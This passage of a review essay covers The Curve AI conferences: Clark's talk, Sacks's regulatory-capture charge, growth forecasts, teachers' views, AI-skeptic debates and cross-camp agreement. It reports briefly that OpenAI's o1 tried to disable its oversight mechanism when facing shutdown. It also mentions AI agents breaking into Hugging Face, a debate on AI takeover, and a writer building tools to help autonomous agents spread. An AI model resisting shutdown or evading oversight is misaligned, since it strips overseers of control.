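In the question session, participants discussed whether Clark's argument depended on AI being truly self-aware. Clark said it didn't. He said Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and that people's inability to fully explain or predict this was frightening enough. His argument is stronger for not relying on self-awareness, but this also means he didn't need to describe AI systems as creatures.

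His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted the labs to listen to unions, social groups and religious leaders. He recalled that a schoolteacher in his wife's family had dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and screaming at it in vain. He urged people to demand information: economic data if they worry about jobs, monitoring of the labs' platforms if they worry about children, and details of misaligned systems if they worry about misalignment.

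The first questioner asked Clark why he was building the company and the monsters if he was so afraid. According to Pariser, Clark replied that Anthropic could use what it learned at the frontier to alert politicians and the public, and so bring about the necessary rules. He admitted that disclosing harms could expose the company to lawsuits, and lightly suggested some protection from liability. Pariser thought Clark was sincere but found the plan wild, and compared it to founding Shell to compete with Exxon out of worry about climate change. He doubted the plan mainly because Anthropic would have to raise roughly $100 billion, and people who invest that much usually get what they want.

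David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar" and a venture capitalist, took the opposite view of Anthropic's motives. The day after Clark published the text, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Sacks's post quoted the one in which Clark had shared the text, so he was responding to the published version of the talk (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

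Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called Sacks's charge a convenient line for accelerationists. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the job, as Fortune reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

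Clark's talk does sound like strategy when he predicts that a public crisis would give politicians cover for more ambitious measures and says that people like him should have policies ready. But he and Amodei were writing about the problem shown by the boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that the company invented the fear to sell its products. Even if the fear is sincere, Anthropic could still profit from the response to it, and Sacks could be right that the rules the company wants would hurt startups.

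### Growth and jobs

Achiam's talk, "The Challenge of the Intelligence Age," was a rough sketch of the next century, based on a thread he had posted that January and reproduces alongside the recording. He argues that AI will upset arrangements that look stable, from domestic politics and markets to people's emotional dependence on one another. The changes, he says, will appear first in the prices of goods and labor. Businesses and countries will then have to change their strategies, and finally people will have to ask what they are for if machines can do everything they care about.

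Mowshowitz admired much of the talk. Achiam acknowledged that he was mostly assuming researchers had solved alignment, and Mowshowitz accepted this because it is reasonable to ask what problems would remain. But he objected to Achiam's unstated assumption that AI's abilities would stop growing wherever further growth would cause bigger trouble. Achiam promised to address this in a longer essay. He was speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, and by the third conference the Golden Gate Institute for AI listed him as independent.

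In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), written just after the second conference, the economist Tom Cunningham noticed the same assumption in academic forecasts. Two well-known ones put AI's contribution to growth at 0.06% and 1% a year, but both effectively assume that AI won't get better. He complained that many people publish timelines but few predict what strong AI would do to output, wages or employment. He knew of only two concrete forecasts that allow for AGI. In one, GDP triples over 15 years, growing about 7.6% a year. In the other, AI automates all work by 2034, and world output is ten times as large by then. In both, wages rise at first and then collapse. Cunningham suggested paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the best.

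Chad Jones of Stanford has a theory of why growth might stay modest even if AI keeps improving. Golden Gate Institute for AI announced that he would present upcoming work on AI and growth at the 2025 conference. It also lists him among past participants, but that doesn't establish that he gave the talk. The work was probably a paper with his colleague Chris Tonetti, which Jones (2025) describes as in progress in his slides for another event that month, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

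*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a Princeton webinar, estimates that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth and argues that "weak links" will restrain an explosion in growth. Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The job then takes one hour instead of ten, so output per worker rises tenfold, but further improvements in those nine steps add nothing. Lambert's argument about AI research has the same structure, and both arguments hold only while people are still needed for the last step.

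Mowshowitz complained that spending on data centers alone had already disproved economists' forecasts that bottlenecks would hold AI's contribution to 0.5% or 1% a year. Mowshowitz confused the GDP added by building data centers with the productivity gains from using AI, which are the subject of the forecasts Cunningham cites.

Most people Pariser heard in 2025 thought that AI was already displacing entry-level workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a well-known paper with a co-author at the conference, had found falling entry-level employment in the fields most exposed to AI. A senior lab official said his company was replacing some junior technical staff with AI agents. Another participant replied that these were rigid, well-specified jobs, and that because the labs know better than anyone how to adapt models to their own needs, they underestimate how hard adapting them will be elsewhere.

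Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic Omidyar Network, said the number of bank tellers collapsed after mobile banking arrived. Optimists often say there are more tellers now than in 1980, before ATMs spread, but he said this was true only until 2008. His example is a reason not to judge a technology by its first version.

### Weingarten and the teachers

Weingarten surprised Mowshowitz by saying that teachers don't worry much about students cheating with ChatGPT. She said they can get around it by setting projects relevant to students' lives. She considers ChatGPT a fine tool but Character.ai, whose chatbots play characters, terrible. She wants phones out of schools and more freedom for teachers to change how they teach. Her central claim was that education is about human interaction.

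Mowshowitz replied that she never explained why. He had learned most things without much interaction, and thought that education was about learning things. He couldn't tell what she had against Alpha School, a network of private schools that relies heavily on AI software for academic teaching, except that it makes teachers less central. He suspected she was protecting jobs. She also praised a vocational program at a high school where fewer than half of students had been graduating. Afterward every student graduated, and 182 of 186 earned a certificate from Future Farmers of America. Mowshowitz thought this suggested that children should spend far less time in school.

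He was right that her central claim needed an argument, though his own schooling is weak evidence against it. She had a better answer by September 2026. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Randi Weingarten on AI and Education*, she again ranked cheating second and said her main concern was "cognitive offloading", or letting a machine do one's thinking. Students could lose something this way even if the software teaches well. Her union had called for no screens through second grade, a policy she said New York and Los Angeles were adopting.

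In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), Weingarten says that people from AI companies and nonprofits gave her dozens of concrete ideas about student privacy and AI safety that her union hadn't considered. She hoped to build them into the union's training for members. Other unionists may be less receptive. Pariser reports that rank-and-file members were complaining about union leaders engaging with AI or the labs at all.

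## Whether the conference brings opposing camps together

Casey Newton didn't think he had heard anyone at the first Curve say that AI development should speed up. Less than two weeks later, he wrote in Platformer that if the organizers wanted "thoughtful collisions" between accelerationists and people who would rather slow down, they fell slightly short of that goal. He found the conference "long on existential dread" but still highly useful.

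Mowshowitz had a similar experience. The organizers' pitch had led him to expect arguments with accelerationists, but he found something closer to an ordinary Lighthaven conference, with plenty of disagreement, nearly all of it friendly. He was a little disappointed, because he had hoped to hear the other side's best arguments and learn to answer them, and he partly blamed himself for not pushing harder. One participant whose posts he finds maddening was perfectly reasonable in person. Some opponents are evidently milder face to face, but that doesn't explain why others weren't there.

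Both men wrote for their own readers, independently of the organizers. Both also worry about AI, so they had little reason to complain that the conference had too few people who disagreed with them unless they had noticed this.

### The critics Newton placed outside

Newton's biggest takeaway was an "enormous disconnect" between AI's critics inside the field and those outside it, who write on social networks and in newsletters. He associated the outsiders with the view that AI "is fake and sucks". In his summary, they argue that large language models can't become superintelligent because they predict text without understanding it. They also argue that making the models bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, and that the companies might never find a way around that. They conclude that the industry will probably never recover what it has spent.

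Newton answered that ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users and that the industry planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure the next year. He wrote that these critics were focused on what AI did badly while researchers were extending what it could do at its best. Marcus had mocked GPT-2 for its arithmetic and GPT-3 for its absurd solutions to everyday problems, but GPT-4 then got his prompts right. As evidence of danger, Newton cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When o1 was given signs that it was about to be shut down, it tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5% of the time.

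Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (2024), called the division between seeing AI as overrated and seeing it as dangerous a false dichotomy, because it can be both. He argued that a system blind to facts is useful for propaganda, and that an army might let a system that makes things up choose its targets. He also said that fixing an example doesn't mean fixing that kind of error, since developers may have trained GPT-4 on the prompts he had published. Although he thought progress was slowing, he argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong justified starting work on a global treaty.

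Marcus was right about the dichotomy, which leaves out views like his own. But Newton has been closer to right than Marcus about the pace of progress. At the 2026 conference, Pariser described progress in AI's abilities as "blistering", and by then AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Other writers rejected Newton's two camps. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024) that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, sorted the skeptics into eight groups in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), with Marcus in a category of his own. Riley thought only one group, which he called the neo-Luddites, came close to Newton's description. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named the journalist Ed Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI, both from that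 group.

Newton stood by his framing in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* (2024). Marcus replied in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* (2024) that diminishing returns had never meant no returns, and challenged Newton to invite him and two other critics onto Hard Fork.

Riley's groups help show who gets into The Curve. The Golden Gate Institute for AI names fifty participants from the first two conferences. They include Marcus, Ted Chiang from Riley's skeptics of AI art, and Sayash Kapoor and the journalist Timothy B. Lee from those who doubt that AI will cause catastrophe. On the other side, they include Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favors light regulation. None of the neo-Luddites Riley names is among the fifty. Neither are Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Abeba Birhane, whom he groups around DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They see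 AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that powerful people have used to oppress others.

About 570 people attended those two conferences, with anyone who went to both counted twice, so some of these critics may have come without being listed. Participants must expect AI to be transformative to be admitted, which could explain the absence of the neo-Luddites. It explains the DAIR group's absence less well, because Riley says they already regard AI and the companies behind it as powerful and dangerous.

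Paris Marx, a technology critic, suggested another reason in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* (2024). Marx thought Newton had come back from an AI safety conference repeating the industry's talking points. In Marx's view, belief in superintelligence benefits AI companies because it steers regulation toward a hypothetical future. Marx preferred the researcher Ali Alkhatib's account of AI as a political project that moves authority from individuals to centralized institutions, but doubted that anyone would hear it at such a conference.

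This was a prediction about AI safety conferences in general, and it has proved only partly true of The Curve. In 2025 participants did discuss the concentration of power, and union leaders were there to argue about it. But Pariser found that people from the labs speculated about society in interesting ways, with little grounding in politics or history.

### Arguments that did take place

Marcus was on the program by the second conference, where Lee shared a panel with him. Lee described the weekend in *AI Skeptics and AI Boosters are Both Wrong* (2025), in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that a lot of the participants were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is coming soon. Fewer thought AI was practically useless.

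Lee disagrees with both groups. Marcus had recently cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies' AI pilots brought little or no return. Lee found that the figure applied to custom business tools, while pilots using general-purpose models succeeded 40% of the time. He compares AI to the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but didn't become common in factories until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. He expects AI to take years, if not decades, to have its full effect for much the same reason.

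Lee also debated Buck Shlegeris, and argued that intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI take over the world, because the world is too chaotic and other AIs that were only slightly less intelligent would be trying to stop it. Pariser thought Lee was patient and compelling. Mowshowitz, who missed the debate, had expected it to be funny and one-sided, apparently in Shlegeris's favor. Pariser says he is more sympathetic to people who see the world as unpredictable, so his verdict may reflect his own views as much as the debate itself.

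The clearest example of opponents making progress is a session, three hours long according to Leicht, in which Kapoor and Kokotajlo set out what they agreed on. Both thought the coding tasks AI can do alone might quadruple in size within a year, and AI revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. They also accepted that there is a big gap between lab progress and real-world use. They still disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thinks is a long way off if it ever happens.

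That result is useful because someone who knew only the titles of their work, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, might have expected them to disagree about the next year as well. Pariser concluded that people often mistake the "normal technology" view for a forecast of slow progress. Leicht adds that Sriram Krishnan of the White House later asked for more conversations between people like these two. Both accounts appeared in the Institute's own newsletter, though Pariser wrote his before letting the organizers republish it.

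### Pins on a board

The conference's poll boards give a very different impression. On one, participants used pins to rate AI on a "technological Richter scale", with cars, electricity and the internet at level 8; fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press at 9; and the rise of the human species at 10. Mowshowitz counted dozens of pins, most of them at 10, with a handful at 9 and a few above 10.

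The board's creator had placed the only pin at 8 himself as a sample, and one of the pins at 9 was also a sample. He had wrongly guessed that some participants would vote lower. So nobody sincerely recorded the view that AI is about as important as the internet.

The board is decent evidence that the people who chose to vote expected enormous change, but it can't show how common that view was at the conference, let alone elsewhere. There were only a few dozen pins for about 350 people, and each voter could see where the earlier pins were.

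The board also didn't reflect the published views of some people who were there that weekend. Lee's comparison with the electric motor would put AI at about 8, and Kapoor's "normal technology" view suggests a similar position. Either they didn't vote or they placed their pins higher than those views imply.

A high pin also doesn't show which camp a person belongs to, since an accelerationist who wants a transformed world and a safety advocate who fears one could both choose 10. On other boards, popular hopes included "everyone lives," and popular fears included "loss of control." On a board about whether misaligned AI or human misuse was the greater worry, nearly everyone answered both.

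### Parallel worlds

The pseudonymous writer Deepfates thought people at the 2025 conference were living in parallel worlds. Deepfates told other participants about working for a "rogue AI" and building technology to help autonomous agents spread, and they responded with polite confusion. Mowshowitz inferred that Deepfates would be content for AIs to take over and was rather disdainful of anyone who objected. Mowshowitz noted that nobody discussed this disagreement, which is about as deep as any at an AI conference can be.

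A shared venue doesn't bring opposing camps together if each person can spend three days in the sessions that suit them. Mowshowitz and Lambert had very different experiences of the conference. Lambert debated when AI would automate AI research, while Mowshowitz avoided those debates where he could and kept meeting people who discussed the future as though that wouldn't happen.

The camps had also shifted. Mowshowitz remembered the organizers billing the first conference as "doomers" against accelerationists, while Lambert described the second as a meeting of Washington and San Francisco types. Mowshowitz compared the change to a television series in which the heroes and villains of the first season join forces against a worse enemy. The enemy he had in mind was the political power of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and of big technology companies that oppose regulation.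 He wrote that participants had argued about trade-offs in 2024 but could now agree on almost any measure that had a chance of passing.

This change is real, but politics contributed to it as much as conversation did. The Institute's list of past participants includes nobody from Nvidia, so the newly friendly camps may have been agreeing about an absent opponent.

### Shared worries

After the 2025 conference, the organizers asked selected participants for their reflections and published them in Second Thoughts, putting some passages in bold for emphasis. The reflections are warm, as one would expect given how they were chosen, but they also contain the most specific claims of agreement between camps.

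Jack Clark wrote that Bay Area alignment researchers and the hard right both worry that AI might badly damage society and think people should be very careful about how they deploy it. He thought they could form a coalition. Joe Allen called the conference "an incubator for ideological mutants", but admitted that he had enjoyed himself.

The two groups might well cooperate on delaying AI, but they would have more trouble agreeing on what to do afterward. In the same collection, Helen Toner recalls talking by the firepit with a renowned researcher who was increasingly optimistic about his approach to building safe superintelligence, a result Allen would hardly welcome.

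Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, went to The Curve to get people to care about privacy. She was surprised to find that leaders on the right and left already did. Almost everyone worried about how much an AI assistant will know once it can read a person's email, calendar, or even home sensor data, and about governments demanding that information from companies. This agreement looks sturdier than Clark's because it doesn't depend on anyone's timeline. Givens asked whether it could lead to a shared solution.

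Sabrina Ross, a privacy and AI policy director at Meta, thought that pessimists and optimists often start from the same facts but disagree about pace, control and trust. Both want transparency, the pessimists so that people can catch early signs of danger and the optimists so that the public will trust and adopt AI. These aims conflict whenever there is something alarming to disclose. For example, a report that a model had deceived its testers would give pessimists the kind of warning they want but would do little to encourage adoption.

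Leicht found the conference a relief from the fight over AI and child safety, because participants disagreed about the problem without making unfair attacks. He also thought more than the others about what would happen afterward. He feared that participants would be drawn back into their factions, and urged each side to stop treating the other's defeat as a goal. Within weeks, a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence confirmed many observers' fears about safety advocates, and angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53, California's new law on frontier AI, made others doubt that accelerationists wanted to compromise. Both sides were preparing to spend heavily on elections.

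The tangible results have been small. Weingarten hoped to use ideas from the conference in her union's training, but nobody in these accounts mentions a bill, paper or campaign that rival camps produced together after meeting at The Curve. Private conversations may have led to results that the participants never publicly credited to the conference. The 2026 letter on pacing AI brought together employees of competing companies, but competitors aren't necessarily opponents in this debate, and Pariser doesn't connect the letter to the conference.

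### Back on Earth

Shakeel Hashim, who moderated Clark's closing talk in 2025, wrote that leaving the conference "felt like coming back from the Moon." In Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* (2025), he wrote that the rest of the world was asking whether the economy could survive an AI crash, while people at The Curve were asking whether democracy could survive an AI boom. Some skeptics attended, he noted, but the distance between the conference and the public remained vast.

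Hashim mostly thought that the public needed to catch up. He also warned the participants that people focused on catastrophe should take the risk of a crash very seriously, since the economic and political fallout would make it harder to prepare for anything else. Participants aren't well placed to consider that warning when the conference admits only people who expect AI to be transformative, even if a crash and a transformation could both happen.

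For some participants, the exclusivity was part of the appeal. Leicht recalls that the writer Afra Wang saw Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, across a table and concluded that she was in "the room where it happens". She wrote an essay about the conference for people outside that room. Leicht said that visitors to the Bay Area get the impression that the real deliberations about AI take place only there, and that this feeling was strongest at The Curve.

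The participants are also young. Pariser, at 45, was one of the older ones in 2025. He put the average age in the mid-30s and said that many of the most powerful people were in their late 20s.

By October 2026 the public had come to share more of the fears held at The Curve. Pariser, writing again in the organizers' newsletter, said that the Hugging Face hack had reached people far from Lighthaven, and that participants knew how little enthusiasm Americans have for AI. He found the conference sunny on the surface but sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. One influential lab employee compared the moment to December 2019, just before Covid spread around the world.

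Slowing AI down had become a mainstream position by then. Pariser says he saw only a small part of the weekend and followed his own interests, so accelerationists may have made their case in sessions he didn't attend.
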